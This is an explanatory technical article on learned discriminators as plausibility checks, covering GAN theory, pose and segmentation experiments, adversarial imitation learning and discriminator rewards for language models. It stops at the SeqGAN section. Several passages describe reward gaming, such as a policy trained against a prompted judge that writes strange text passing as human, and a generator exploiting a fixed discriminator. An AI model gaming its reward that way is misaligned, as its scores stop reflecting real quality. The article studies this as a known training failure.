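# Learned discriminators as plausibility checks on AI outputs

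## What is a learned discriminator, and when is one useful?

A learned discriminator is a machine-learning model that estimates whether an output came from a collection of genuine examples or from another model. Learned discriminators took their present form in 2014 as a way to train image generators, and researchers have since applied them to human poses, short stories, bug fixes and mathematical reasoning. People use one when they can collect good outputs but cannot write down what makes them good.

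Pose estimation, in which a program marks each pedestrian's joints in street video to form a skeleton, is a clear case for a learned discriminator. Labelling thousands of frames by hand is expensive. An alternative is to write rules that any valid answer must obey and penalise the program when it breaks them. This works well for a swinging pendulum, whose motion follows a short formula, but people are harder. Ren, Stewart and colleagues (2018) observed in *Adversarial Constraint Learning for Structured Prediction* that it is difficult to write a logical or algebraic formula for skeletons that "look like a walking person". A skeleton can satisfy rules about the length of a thigh and the range of a knee and still be in a posture no person would hold. Recordings of real people moving are plentiful, however, so Ren and colleagues trained a second model to tell genuine skeletons from the program's,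 and trained the program until the second model had trouble doing so. The genuine skeletons could come from recordings of any people walking, not just those in the same videos.

The skeleton-drawing program is the generator, the model being trained or whose outputs are being inspected. The genuine skeletons are the reference examples. The method is the same whether people wrote such examples, instruments measured them or a simulator computed them. The second model, the discriminator, estimates an output's plausibility, meaning how hard the output is to tell apart from the reference examples. An output is correct if it does what its own input or task requires, so a plausible output can still be incorrect. For example, a skeleton in mid-stride is plausible but incorrect if the man in the video is standing still.

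### The adversarial game

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) proposed training the generator and the discriminator together, as opponents in a game. It compared the generator to a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police, with each side improving because the other does. This design is now called a generative adversarial network, or GAN. The generator G is a neural network that turns random noise z into an output G(z). The discriminator D is a second network that takes an output y and returns D(y), an estimate between 0 and 1 of the probability that y is genuine.

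Each network has a loss, a number that training pushes down. The discriminator's loss is

−[average of log D(y) over reference examples] − [average of log(1 − D(y)) over generated outputs]

and it is small when D returns values near 1 for reference examples and near 0 for generated outputs. The generator's loss is

average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over noise z

and it falls as D returns higher values for generated outputs. The reference examples do not appear in the generator's loss at all. Everything the generator learns about them arrives through D.

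Each round of training starts with the discriminator. The algorithm draws a batch of reference examples and a batch of noise, runs the noise through G, scores the examples and G's outputs with D, and moves D's parameters a small step in the direction that lowers its loss. After k such steps, it holds D fixed, draws new noise and moves G's parameters one step, following the slope of the loss back through D and G's output into G. Goodfellow and colleagues used k = 1, which requires the least computation. Training D to completion in every round would take too much computation, and D would overfit on a finite set of examples.

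They also recommended a change to the generator's loss. Early in training, the generated outputs are poor and D confidently rejects them, returning a probability of, say, 0.01. D computes that probability by squashing an internal score into the range from 0 to 1, and the slope of log(1 − D) with respect to that score is then only 0.01 in magnitude. The generator therefore gets almost no guidance when its outputs are worst. If G instead maximises log D(G(z)), the slope is 0.99, and training still has the same fixed point.

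### What the score measures

The score of an ideal discriminator has a simple formula. Let p(y) be the frequency of output y among the reference examples and q(y) its frequency among the generated ones. The discriminator then maximises the sum, over all outputs y, of

p(y) log D(y) + q(y) log(1 − D(y)).

If D is flexible enough to take any value at any y, each term of the sum can reach its own maximum separately. Setting the derivative with respect to D(y) to zero gives p(y)/D(y) = q(y)/(1 − D(y)), and rearranging gives

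D∗(y) = p(y) / (p(y) + q(y)).

The second derivative is negative, so this is a maximum. An output that is equally common in both collections scores one half.

Suppose that pedestrians' poses come in three types, and that the generator overproduces one of them and never produces another.

| Pose | Frequency among reference examples, p | Frequency among generated outputs, q | Optimal score, p/(p + q) |
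|---|---|---|---|
| Striding | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Standing | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.75 |
| Crouching | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |

Striding gets the lowest score even though it is the most common genuine pose. The striding skeletons may all be fine, but the generator produces too many of them. If it cut their share from 0.9 to 0.3, the score for striding would rise to 0.67 with no change to the skeletons themselves. Crouching scores 1 because the generator never produces it, and it would still score 1 if the crouching skeletons were recording errors. The score measures how common an output is among the reference examples relative to the generated ones. It reflects quality only to the extent that good outputs are more common among the reference examples, so a high score is limited evidence about the quality of any single output.

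Goodfellow and colleagues also used the formula to work out what the generator minimises. Substituting D∗ into the discriminator's objective gives −log 4 + 2 × JSD(p, q), where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The JSD is the mean of two Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences, one from p to the midpoint m = (p + q)/2 and one from q to m. The KL divergence from p to m is the average of log(p(y)/m(y)) over outputs drawn from p. The JSD is zero when p and q are identical and has a maximum of log 2, about 0.69, when they share no outputs. For the three poses it is about 0.08. Since −log 4 is a constant, a generator that lowers the objective against an ideal discriminator brings q closer to p. The objective is lowest when the two distributions match, and D∗ is then one half everywhere.

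The proof of convergence assumes that the discriminator reaches its optimum in every round and that the generator's output frequencies can shift freely, but neither is guaranteed with real networks. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) states that the convergence results do not apply to deep networks, which learn by adjusting parameters. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged the lack of guarantees and pointed to how well such networks perform in practice. The Jensen–Shannon divergence results from the particular objective given to the discriminator in the 2014 game. Lecture notes from the University of Washington present that game as one instance of a general method, in which a different objective for the discriminator gives a different divergence between p and q.

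The best-known departure from the original game deals with distributions that do not overlap. *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) gives the example of genuine outputs on one vertical line in the plane and generated outputs on a parallel line at distance θ. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is log 2 for every θ except zero, so moving the generated line closer brings no improvement until the lines coincide. The Wasserstein distance is the least average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. Here it equals θ, so it shrinks steadily as the lines approach. To estimate it, Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the discriminator with a critic, which returns any real number and learns to make its average over reference examples exceed its average over generated outputs by as much as possible. The critic's values may not change faster than the outputs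 do, because without this limit on its slope the gap could grow without bound. Arjovsky and colleagues enforced the limit by clipping the network's weights to a narrow range, a method they called terrible. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) replaced clipping with a penalty on the slope. It also explains that the network is called a critic because it is not trained to classify. Its values are not probabilities, and p/(p + q) does not describe them. Ren and colleagues used this version for their skeletons. Arjovsky and colleagues argued that a fully trained critic makes it impossible for the generator to collapse onto a few kinds of output, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, denies that the Wasserstein objective removes the problem.

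### From images to language models

With images, the slope of D can pass back into G, because a slightly different pixel gives a slightly different score. This doesn't work with text, because a language model emits discrete tokens (words or pieces of words), which can't be changed by small amounts. *Fine-tuning Large Language Models with Generative Reward Modelling* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes this obstacle and the usual way round it, reinforcement learning. The model writes a complete answer, receives a number called the reward, and shifts its probabilities towards answers with higher rewards. A generator that learns this way is called a policy, written π. When the reward is a discriminator's estimate that behaviour looks like an expert's, the method is called adversarial imitation. Zhang and colleagues tried it on GPT-2 and on models with 1.4 billion parameters, which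 are very small by present standards, so their results are mostly of historical interest.

Policies for language almost always train with a second term beside the reward. For a prompt x, the policy maximises

average reward − β × KL(π(·|x) ‖ π₀(·|x))

where π₀ is a starting model that stays fixed, and β sets the strength of the KL penalty. The penalty grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of the starting model. A policy that drifts into strange text to gain a little reward may lose more to the penalty than it gains.

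The reward can be any increasing function of D. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) uses log D. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) uses D directly, because it stays between 0 and 1 and never penalises a correct answer. The paper shows that this choice corresponds to another divergence, called Vincze–Le Cam. In the three-pose example, the generator's average reward is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.435. Against an ideal discriminator, the highest average it can reach is 0.5, when its frequencies exactly match the reference frequencies.

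In both projects, a function called a feature map first reduces each answer to chosen properties, and the discriminator compares only those properties. Wiliński and colleagues reduce each answer to eight numbers: a helpfulness score, a harmlessness score, five topic proportions and a length. p and q are then frequencies of feature values rather than of whole answers. Two answers with the same eight numbers get the same score, however different their text is.

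### Reward models, judges, rubrics and verifiers

A discriminator is one of several tools that give an output a numerical score. It is easy to confuse with the others because all of them can supply the reward in the same training loop. They differ most in what someone has to provide beforehand. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) groups training methods by whether they need a verifier, preferences or demonstrations. Methods that use a discriminator belong to the last group.

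To train a preference-based reward model, people read two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The model then learns a score s by maximising log σ(s(chosen) − s(rejected)), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. According to Zhang and colleagues, the main attraction of a discriminator is that it doesn't need this ranked data.

A reward model can rank answers exactly as a discriminator does. Wiliński and colleagues consider the case where the chosen answer is always an expert's and the rejected answer always a model's. The best possible score then ranks answers by log p(y) − log q(y), which gives the same order as D∗. The difference between a reward model and a discriminator is therefore whether anyone compared the two answers on their merits, not the loss function. A person can prefer a rare answer to a common one, or the model's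 answer to the expert's, but a label that records only where an answer came from can't represent those preferences.

A language model used as a judge needs only a prompt, with no training examples for the task. *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes this as the dominant way of evaluating language models. The result measures what that judge favours under that prompt. A judge can also be prompted to do a discriminator's task. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) shows a judge one response from a real user and one from the model, and asks it to rate on a scale from 1 to 7 which one the human wrote. The reward stops rising at 5, on the reasoning that a model response that looks much more human than the real user's is a sign of gaming.

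A policy trained against a prompted judge can learn to game it. *Echo-N1* (2025) asked a prompted judge whether a sentence came from a human or a machine and used the answer as a reward. The reward kept rising while the policy wrote strange text that passed as human. The paper collected these outputs, tested several leading models on them, and concluded that it needed to train its own judge. This is only one case, but it shows why one might train a discriminator on the generator's actual outputs.

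A rubric is a written list of criteria. In *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026), a language model answers yes or no for each criterion, and the score is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, an answer that meets the criteria weighted 3 and 1 scores 4/6, or about 0.67. Rubrics have the great advantage that anyone can read them, but someone, or some model, has to put quality into words, which brings back the difficulty with the walking person. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) also notes that rubric rewards depend heavily on the quality of whatever checks answers against the rubric.

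A verifier checks an output against a stated criterion, such as unit tests for a program or a known answer for a sum. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats it as the limiting case of a rubric, with correctness as the only criterion. A verifier is hard to beat where one exists, but *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) points out that its usefulness depends on having a ground truth to verify against. It also does not measure anything outside its criterion. Damani and colleagues give the example of a patch that replaces an entire function with correct but unrecognisable code. The patch passes every test but is of little use to the programmer who has to maintain it.

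| Device | What it needs | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminator | Reference examples and the generator's own outputs | How common an output is among reference examples relative to generated ones |
| Preference-trained reward model | Comparisons between outputs, usually by people | Which outputs the raters would choose |
| Language model as judge | A prompt and a capable model | The judge's opinion under that prompt |
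| Rubric | Written criteria and someone or something to apply them | The weighted share of criteria that the output meets |
| Verifier | A known answer, a test or another exact check | Whether the output meets the stated criterion |

A discriminator is most useful when there are good examples but no verifier or decent rubric. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025), for example, trains a critic for reasoning tasks from expert demonstrations, without a verifier or preference data. If unit tests cover everything that matters about a program, a discriminator adds a new source of error for little gain. If the reference examples are mediocre, a discriminator will steer the generator towards mediocre outputs.

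### Training signal or filter

A discriminator's score can serve as a training signal, which changes the generator, or as a filter, which selects among finished outputs and leaves the generator unchanged. Best-of-N, for instance, is a filter that samples N answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score.

Wiliński and colleagues tried both with the same method. Their reference examples were answers GPT-5.1 wrote for an adult or for a child, and they trained a separate discriminator for each audience. For the filter, they sampled 16 answers per prompt from GPT-OSS-20B. The discriminators usually scored reference answers higher than model answers. A randomly chosen reference answer outscored a randomly chosen model answer about 83% of the time for adults and 91% for children. Yet when another language model compared the filter's pick with a random candidate from the same 16, the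 pick won only 58.2% of the time, excluding ties.

The gap makes sense because the discriminator had learned to separate GPT-5.1's answers from the policy's, while the filter had to separate the policy's answers from one another, which is harder when the candidates are much alike. The score seemed to help more as a training signal. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, won 79.0% of its decided comparisons against its original version after ordinary fine-tuning on the reference answers, and 85.8% after further training on the discriminator's reward. The figures for the two uses come from different models and different comparisons, so they don't show which use works better, and a single language model judged the answers in both cases.

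Picking the highest-scoring candidate does not reproduce the reference distribution, even when every score is exactly right. In the three-pose example, a best-of-16 filter keeps a standing skeleton (score 0.75) whenever at least one is among the candidates. The generator produces standing skeletons with a frequency of 0.1, so this happens for about 81% of prompts, although standing makes up only 30% of the reference examples. The filter still keeps no crouching skeletons, because the generator never produces any.

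Training can overshoot in the same way if the discriminator is fixed, meaning it is trained once and then frozen while the generator changes. A generator that never finds the crouching pose then scores highest by producing only standing skeletons. This is a small instance of mode collapse, the loss of variety in a generator's outputs. A fixed discriminator is also an easier target for discriminator exploitation, in which the generator raises its score through features that do not make the output better. It would keep scoring standing skeletons at 0.75 even after the generator stopped producing anything else. A co-trained discriminator keeps learning from the generator's current outputs, as in the 2014 game, so its optimal score for standing would drop to 0.3/1.3, or about 0.23, reducing the reward for producing more standing skeletons.

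## How does a discriminator teach a model what a valid output looks like?

Many machine-learning tasks, known as structured prediction, call for an output whose parts have to fit together. A skeleton is a set of joint positions, a parsed sentence is a tree, and a fully labelled street scene has a category for every pixel. The number of possible outputs usually grows exponentially with the size of the input, and most of them are nonsense. A model that does well on each part can still get the whole wrong. For example, a program that guesses each foot's position separately may put both feet on the same leg.

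Before discriminators, a common remedy was to write constraints by hand. Pan, Mehta and Srikumar (2020), in *Learning Constraints for Structured Prediction Using Rectifier Networks*, give the example of a program that extracts facts from text, where a rule can forbid the relation "married to" if either party is not a person. Stewart and Ermon showed in 2017 that a model could learn to track objects in this way, with no labels at all. If f is the model and h is a penalty for breaking the rules, training minimises

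[sum of h(f(x)) over unlabelled inputs x] + R(f)

where R discourages degenerate solutions. Rules often have trivial solutions (a pendulum that hangs still also obeys the laws of motion), so R matters. A label covers one input while a rule covers the whole dataset, which makes rules cheap if someone can write them. But writing them takes expertise, and each new task may need new ones.

### Adversarial constraint learning

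Ren and colleagues kept this set-up and replaced the hand-written h with a discriminator. Their method, adversarial constraint learning, needs a collection of inputs, such as video frames, and an unmatched collection of valid outputs. The method assumes only that the right answers for all the frames, taken together, have the same distribution as the valid outputs. The loss is

L_A = [average of D(y) over valid outputs y] − [average of D(f(x)) over inputs x]

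As in the Wasserstein version of the game, D learns to widen this gap and f learns to narrow it.

The discriminator D receives only the skeleton, not the frame x it came from, so it can penalise an implausible skeleton but not a plausible one that belongs to a different frame. The model could exploit this by memorising a set of valid trajectories and outputting those regardless of the video.

Ren and colleagues closed the loophole through the design of the model. A small network r takes one frame and returns one position. The model's output for n consecutive frames is then just the list

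f(x₁, …, xₙ) = [r(x₁), …, r(xₙ)]

and D scores the whole list. The network r has no access to the neighbouring frames and no information about where in the sequence its frame falls. If it ignored the picture, it would return the same position every time, and D would easily reject a pendulum that never moves. To produce a convincing swing, r has to respond to something in the picture that changes as a swing does. In a video of a pendulum, that is most likely to be the pendulum.

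In the first experiment, Ren and colleagues trained a tracker to follow a pendulum's ball in a 170-frame video, keeping 34 frames for testing. They saw by eye that the pendulum took about 12 frames to swing back and forth, so they wrote a simulator that produced sine waves with a fixed amplitude and a random period of 10 to 14 frames. The discriminator compared five-frame stretches of the simulator's output with stretches of the same length from the tracker. The tracker trained without labels, and its predictions had a correlation of 96.3% with the ball's true horizontal position, compared with 96.6% for a tracker trained with hand-written constraints.

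With 34 test frames, the difference between those figures is too small to matter. More importantly, the simulator is itself a formula, so someone still had to know how pendulums move, and that expertise went into producing examples instead of writing a penalty. It also matters that correlation is unaffected by a constant offset or an error of scale, so a tracker that placed the ball ten pixels too far to the left in every frame would have scored just as well.

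### The shifted skeleton

An offset of that kind did appear in the second experiment, on human poses. Ren and colleagues took videos of people performing a "jump and side-kick" and trained r to locate six joints: the hips, knees and feet. They had 549 usable frames in 35 groups, and used 28 groups for training and 7 for testing. They simulated the reference examples here too, because the legs of someone doing this move form roughly a widening trapezoid, which is much easier to simulate than to turn into precise constraints.

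Some runs also had labels for a few of the training groups. In those runs the model minimised

L_A + α × [average error on the labelled frames]

where α sets the weight of the labels. A predicted joint counted as correct if it fell within a tenth of the person's height or width, whichever was larger, of the true position. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for each joint, averaged over 50 random splits of the data. The last column is the mean of the six joints.

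| Labelled groups (of 28) | Training | Left hip | Left knee | Left foot | Right hip | Right knee | Right foot | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Discriminator only | 68.1 | 73.3 | 60.5 | 66.7 | 67.3 | 58.3 | 65.7 |
| 1 | Labels only | 54.5 | 57.3 | 54.6 | 53.6 | 49.8 | 43.6 | 52.3 |
| 1 | Labels and discriminator | 85.3 | 85.1 | 81.5 | 84.8 | 85.3 | 73.9 | 82.7 |
| 3 | Labels only | 82.8 | 79.4 | 67.2 | 80.9 | 75.3 | 62.0 | 74.6 |
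| 3 | Labels and discriminator | 87.6 | 91.0 | 83.3 | 86.0 | 87.5 | 75.5 | 85.1 |
| 7 | Labels only | 90.9 | 86.4 | 82.2 | 88.9 | 83.9 | 73.4 | 84.3 |
| 7 | Labels and discriminator | 94.7 | 93.5 | 84.2 | 93.7 | 89.9 | 81.6 | 89.6 |

With no labels, the model found the right shape for the legs in each frame but put them in slightly the wrong place, and the error was the same from frame to frame. The people in the videos were not always at the centre of the picture, so the discriminator had no basis for rating a correctly placed skeleton as more plausible than one slightly to one side.

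Even a perfect discriminator with unlimited data would not have helped. Suppose that some change to the outputs, such as moving every skeleton slightly to the left, leaves the collection of valid outputs looking the same overall. If a model's correct outputs match that collection, its changed outputs match it too, so L_A is the same for both. Likewise, the mirror image of a pendulum's swing is also a valid swing, so a tracker that confused left with right would have scored just as well under D.

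One labelled group repaired most of the damage, raising the mean from 65.7% to 82.7%. A constant shift produces the same error in every labelled frame, so the 14 to 17 frames in a group were enough to reveal it. The same labels without the discriminator gave only 52.3%. Ren and colleagues also tried virtual adversarial training, which instead uses unlabelled frames to train a model to give stable outputs when its input changes slightly. It reached 54.8%. The model learned what legs look like from the discriminator and where they were from the labels.

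The discriminator helped less as more labels became available. A model trained with it on three labelled groups matched one trained without it on seven. With all 28 groups labelled, the discriminator raised mean accuracy from 93.5% to 95.4%, but accuracy on the right foot fell by two points. These are good results for scarce labels, although they come from one movement and six joints, and the simulator was built for that movement.

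The third experiment used a discriminator to learn from incomplete records. The task was to predict indoor and outdoor temperature and humidity from previous readings, but some records were missing humidity values. Ordinary supervised training could not use those records. The discriminator could still learn from their temperatures because it needed only examples of valid readings. The supervised model had lower error on the training data than the model trained with the discriminator, but higher error on the test data, which is the usual sign of overfitting.

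### Segmentation and body shape

The pose experiment used the discriminator mainly to make up for missing labels. A discriminator can also help when every training example has a label, if the ordinary loss scores each part of the output separately. In semantic segmentation, for example, a model assigns a category such as "sky" or "grass" to every pixel of a photograph, and the standard loss scores each pixel on its own. It penalises a cow's ragged outline or a speck of "boat" in the middle of a field only as a few wrong pixels among many thousands.

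*Semantic Segmentation using Adversarial Networks* (Luc, Couprie and colleagues, 2016) added a discriminator that took in all or a large region of the label map and was trained to distinguish human-made maps from the model's. The segmentation model minimised the usual pixel loss plus a penalty for maps that the discriminator classified as generated. In some versions the discriminator also received the photograph, which could, at least in principle, allow it to reject a tidy map that belongs to a different photograph. However, preliminary experiments on the larger of the two datasets showed no difference when the photograph was added.

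Luc and colleagues also worried that the discriminator might learn a shortcut. In a human-made map, each pixel has probability 1 for one category and 0 for the rest. A model's map contains values in between, such as 0.8 for "grass" and 0.2 for "tree". A discriminator could separate the two kinds of map perfectly by checking for fractions, without learning anything about shapes. Luc and colleagues tried two ways of hiding this difference. One multiplied the photograph by each map, and the other softened the human-made maps so that they contained fractions too. Both performed about as well as the version with unaltered maps, and even in that version the discriminator did not separate the maps perfectly. The worry was still reasonable, because a discriminator learns whatever separates the two collections most easily, which may have nothing to do with quality.

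The results depended heavily on the dataset. The usual measure, intersection over union, is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by the total area that either covers, averaged over categories. On Stanford Background, which has 573 training images, the discriminator raised the score from 51.3% to 54.3%. On PASCAL VOC 2012, with 10,582 training images and a stronger model, the best version with a discriminator scored 73.3% on the test set, compared with 73.1% without one. Luc and colleagues call the gains on the larger dataset small but consistent, although 0.2 points could easily be noise. They suggest that the smaller dataset left more room for improvement because the model was more likely to overfit it. In the pose experiment too, the discriminator helped most when labelled data was scarce.

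According to the survey *Image Segmentation Using Deep Learning* (2020), Hung and colleagues later trained a segmentation model with the pixel loss, the adversarial loss, and a semi-supervised loss that also used the discriminator's output, in the form of a confidence map.

Recovering a three-dimensional body from a single photograph is a harder problem, because the photograph doesn't settle the answer. Many different bodies project onto the same flat image, including some with impossible joints. Kanazawa, Black and colleagues (2017), in *End-to-end Recovery of Human Shape and Pose*, trained a network to output the parameters of a standard body model: ten numbers for the body's shape, the rotations of 23 joints, and the position of the camera. Their training photographs came with the two-dimensional locations of the joints, which annotators can mark by hand. The loss was

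L = λ × (reprojection error + 3D error, where 3D data exist) + adversarial loss

The reprojection error is the distance between the joints marked in the photograph and the predicted body's joints projected onto it. The adversarial loss came from discriminators that used about 720,000 motion-capture body poses, with no matching photographs, as reference examples.

There were 25 of these discriminators. One examined the body's shape, 23 examined one joint each, and one examined all the joints together. A single-joint discriminator in effect learns how far that joint can bend, which earlier methods had specified by hand. The all-joint discriminator is meant to catch combinations that are impossible even though each joint is within its range. Each discriminator has a small input, so each could be a small network, which made training more stable. Without the division into parts, the model did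 not learn to produce plausible bodies.

The two main losses, the reprojection error and the discriminator loss, each prevent a failure that the other allows. When Kanazawa and colleagues train the network without the discriminators or any 3D data, it produces what they call "monsters", bodies with grotesque limbs and proportions whose joints still project almost perfectly onto the marked points. A discriminator alone would accept any natural body in any pose, whatever the photograph showed. Together the losses require a natural body that fits the photograph. Kanazawa and colleagues also credit the reprojection error with preventing mode collapse, because the network has to match all the different poses in the photographs. The evidence for the discriminators' contribution is convincing, though it consists of pictures rather than a measured error.

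On Human3.6M, a standard benchmark filmed in a laboratory, the model's average joint error was 56.8 mm when trained with paired 3D data and 66.5 mm without it. Earlier methods that produced a full body from detected joints had errors of 80.7 mm or more. Some methods that predicted only the joints had lower errors than either version, with the best at 47.7 mm.

These errors were measured after aligning the predicted skeleton with the true one, which removes any error in overall placement. Kanazawa and colleagues also reported errors with and without alignment on another version of the benchmark, where dropping the paired data added about 9 mm to the aligned error and about 19 mm to the unaligned one. Much of the paired data's contribution was therefore to overall placement, which is also what the labels contributed in the pose experiment.

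Discriminators are only one way to learn what a plausible body looks like. *PCHMR* (2026) divides current body recovery methods into those that predict a body directly from pixels and those that repeatedly adjust a body until it fits the image. It reports that the second group produces higher-quality bodies but is often too slow for real-time use. It names HuMoR and Pose-NDF as examples of priors that help the fitting, and neither is a discriminator.

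### Constraints that a person can read

The main drawback of replacing written rules with a discriminator is that people can't read what it has learned. A low score doesn't show which rule a skeleton broke. Pan and colleagues looked for a way to learn readable rules from examples.

They trained a small network to tell valid structures from invalid ones. The valid structures came from labelled data, and they made the invalid ones by altering valid structures slightly, or by altering the features that describe them. This differs from adversarial training, in which the negative examples are the generator's own outputs and change as it learns. Let ψ be a list of features of the input and output, such as which labels appear next to each other. The network has K hidden units, and it accepts a structure if

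max(0, w₁·ψ + b₁) + … + max(0, w_K·ψ + b_K) ≤ 1

where the weights w and constants b are what it learns. This is equivalent to a list of simple linear rules. The left-hand side adds up the positive terms and drops the negative ones, so it equals the largest total that any selection of the K terms can give. It stays at or below 1 exactly when every selection does. With two units, for example, the first term must be at most 1, the second must be at most 1, and so must their sum. K units give 2^K − 1 such rules.

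One task was to label people, places and organisations in a sentence and the relations between them. One rule the network learned adds a number for the type of the first entity, a number for the relation and a constant, and rejects the combination if the total is negative. The number is −1.90 for a location, 3.53 for a person and −2.84 for the relation "kill", and the constant is 0.32. The total is therefore −4.42 for a location that kills someone, which the rule rejects, and 1.01 for a person who kills someone, which it allows. Pan and colleagues inspected the learned rules and found that together they permitted exactly the same outputs as the rules experts had written for the task.

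Oddly, the model trained with the learned rules did worse than the one trained with the experts' rules. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 38.2% versus 41.5% for relations and 83.1% versus 84.1% for entities. Pan and colleagues attribute this to the solver, which may choose differently among equally good solutions each time it runs. That may be right, but the three-point gap for relations seems large for that explanation.

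On a second task, splitting bibliography entries into fields such as author, title and journal, the learned rules raised accuracy from 87.3% to 90.6%. Rules that other researchers had written specifically for citations did better, at 92.5%. On a third task, dividing sentences into phrases, the benefit again depended on the amount of data. With 1% of the training sentences, the best learned rules raised accuracy from 81.3% to 86.5%. With all the training sentences, the best constrained model reached 93.9%, below the 94.8% of an unconstrained model that used an exact search.

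The readability also has limits. The citation networks had ten hidden units each, which gives 1,023 rules per network, too many to read one by one. Someone also has to choose the features in advance, and the rules can only cover what those features capture. This works for labels and relations, where a handful of yes-or-no features captures most of what matters. The right features are less obvious for the posture of a walking person.

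### From outputs to behaviour

When a model produces actions rather than a skeleton or a label map, each action changes the situation in which the next one takes place. The simplest way to copy an expert is behavioural cloning, which trains a policy using each recorded situation as an input and the expert's action as its label. Small mistakes lead the policy into situations the expert never met, where it makes larger mistakes because it has no examples to follow.

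Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, compared the policy's behaviour as a whole with the expert's. The quantity they compared is the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy is in state s and takes action a:

ρ(s, a) = π(a|s) × [sum over time steps t of γᵗ × the probability of being in state s at step t]

The discount γ, a number below 1, gives later steps less weight. Only one policy has any given occupancy measure, so a policy whose occupancy measure matched the expert's exactly would be the expert's policy. With a limited number of recordings, an exact match is the wrong goal, because the policy could never do anything the recordings don't contain. Ho and Ermon instead minimised the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, the same divergence as in the original adversarial game, with an optional bonus for keeping the policy's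 actions varied.

Training repeats the following steps:

1. Run the policy in its environment and record the states and actions.
2. Update the discriminator D(s, a) to separate these records from the expert's.
3. Give each recorded step the reward −log(1 − D(s, a)), which is high when the step looks like the expert's.
4. Update the policy by reinforcement learning, with a limit on how far it can change at once.

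Ho and Ermon define D the other way round, so in their notation the policy minimizes log D. Reinforcement learning is necessary because the gradient of D cannot pass back through an environment with unknown dynamics. The discriminator receives both the state and the action, so it can detect an action that is wrong for the current state but would be normal in another. The discriminator in the pose experiment received no such context for its input.

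Ho and Ermon tested the method on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a humanoid run. They trained the expert policies on each task's true cost function, so they could measure how well the imitators performed the task itself, not just how well the imitators fooled the discriminator. On the humanoid, behavioural cloning never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance, while the adversarial method equalled the expert at every dataset size they tried. On the other difficult tasks, the adversarial method nearly always reached at least 70%. Behavioural cloning did better on one task, Reacher, where it needed fewer demonstrations.

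The adversarial method needed few demonstrations, but it needed about as many steps in the environment as training the expert on the true cost function had taken. That is acceptable in a simulator but could be prohibitive on a real robot. *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (2024) describes Ho and Ermon's paper as the best-known work of its kind and perhaps one of the most influential.

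Pure imitation has an obvious limit, which is that the policy learns to do what the expert did and nothing else. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *AMP*, wanted animated characters that could perform new tasks while moving naturally. They used a discriminator only for the second part. At each step the character receives

reward = 0.5 × task reward + 0.5 × style reward

Success at the task is easy to define, so the task reward is an ordinary formula that measures, for example, progress towards a target. Natural movement is hard to define, so the style reward comes from a discriminator that compares the character's motion with recorded clips. Peng and colleagues call this discriminator an adversarial motion prior, by analogy with the pose discriminators that Kanazawa and colleagues had used.

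Suppose a character lurches straight to its target and earns a task reward of 1 and a style reward of 0.2. If each reward has a weight of 0.5, its total is 0.6. If it walks there a little more slowly and earns 0.8 and 0.75, its total is 0.775, so training favours the walk. Weights of 0.9 for the task and 0.1 for style would reverse this, giving the lurch 0.92 and the walk 0.795.

The older approach trained the character to track a particular clip and penalized each deviation from it. That requires a formula for how different two poses are and a way to choose which clip to follow at each moment. The motion prior needs neither, because it compares the character's movement with the whole collection of clips. On an obstacle course, for example, the task reward can be forward progress alone, and the clips can show running, jumping and rolling. The character learns through training which movement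 suits which obstacle. Peng and colleagues report results comparable in quality to those of the best tracking methods.

Learning from motion clips required several changes to the imitation method. The clips show how a body moved but not the forces its muscles applied, so there are no expert actions to compare with the character's. The discriminator therefore judges transitions from one state to the next, D(s, s′). A feature map reduces each state to the speed and rotation of the pelvis, the angles and speeds of the joints, and the positions of the hands and feet. These features leave out the character's goal, so the same discriminator can be used for many tasks.

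They also changed the loss, to avoid the weak guidance that a confident discriminator gives in the original game. Peng and colleagues trained D to return 1 for recorded transitions and −1 for the character's, and used the reward

style reward = max(0, 1 − 0.25 × (D − 1)²)

This reward is 1 when D returns 1, 0.75 when D returns 0, and 0 when D returns −1. Training also penalizes D for having a nonzero slope at the recorded transitions. Without this penalty, D may push a generator that has reached natural motion past it. Peng and colleagues found the penalty crucial for stable training. They trained D on stored past movements of the character as well as its latest ones, which kept D from overfitting to the most recent batch.

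A simulated character may be unable to match the clips exactly, since its body differs from that of the actor who was recorded. A sufficiently good discriminator could then always tell the character's movement from the actor's. The method worked anyway, because the character needs only a signal that improves as its movement gets closer to the recordings. It also worked for styles that nobody would call good movement in general, such as "zombie" and "stealthy". A character trained on zombie clips earns its style reward by moving like a zombie.

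## Can a discriminator replace a missing verifier when training a language model?

Writing is also a sequence of actions, in which the state is the text so far and the action is the next word, so adversarial imitation can in principle be applied to language models. Researchers were trying this by 2016, with disappointing results. Recent attempts have gone better. In tests on small models, training with a discriminator gave between about half and nearly all of the improvement that a verifier would have given, and the share was highest where answers were easy to check.

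### The first adversarial text generators

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SeqGAN*, used reinforcement learning to get round the problem of discrete words. One obstacle remained, which was that the discriminator could only score a finished sentence, while the generator needed to learn which words had helped. Their solution was to let the generator finish the sentence N times from a given word and average the scores:

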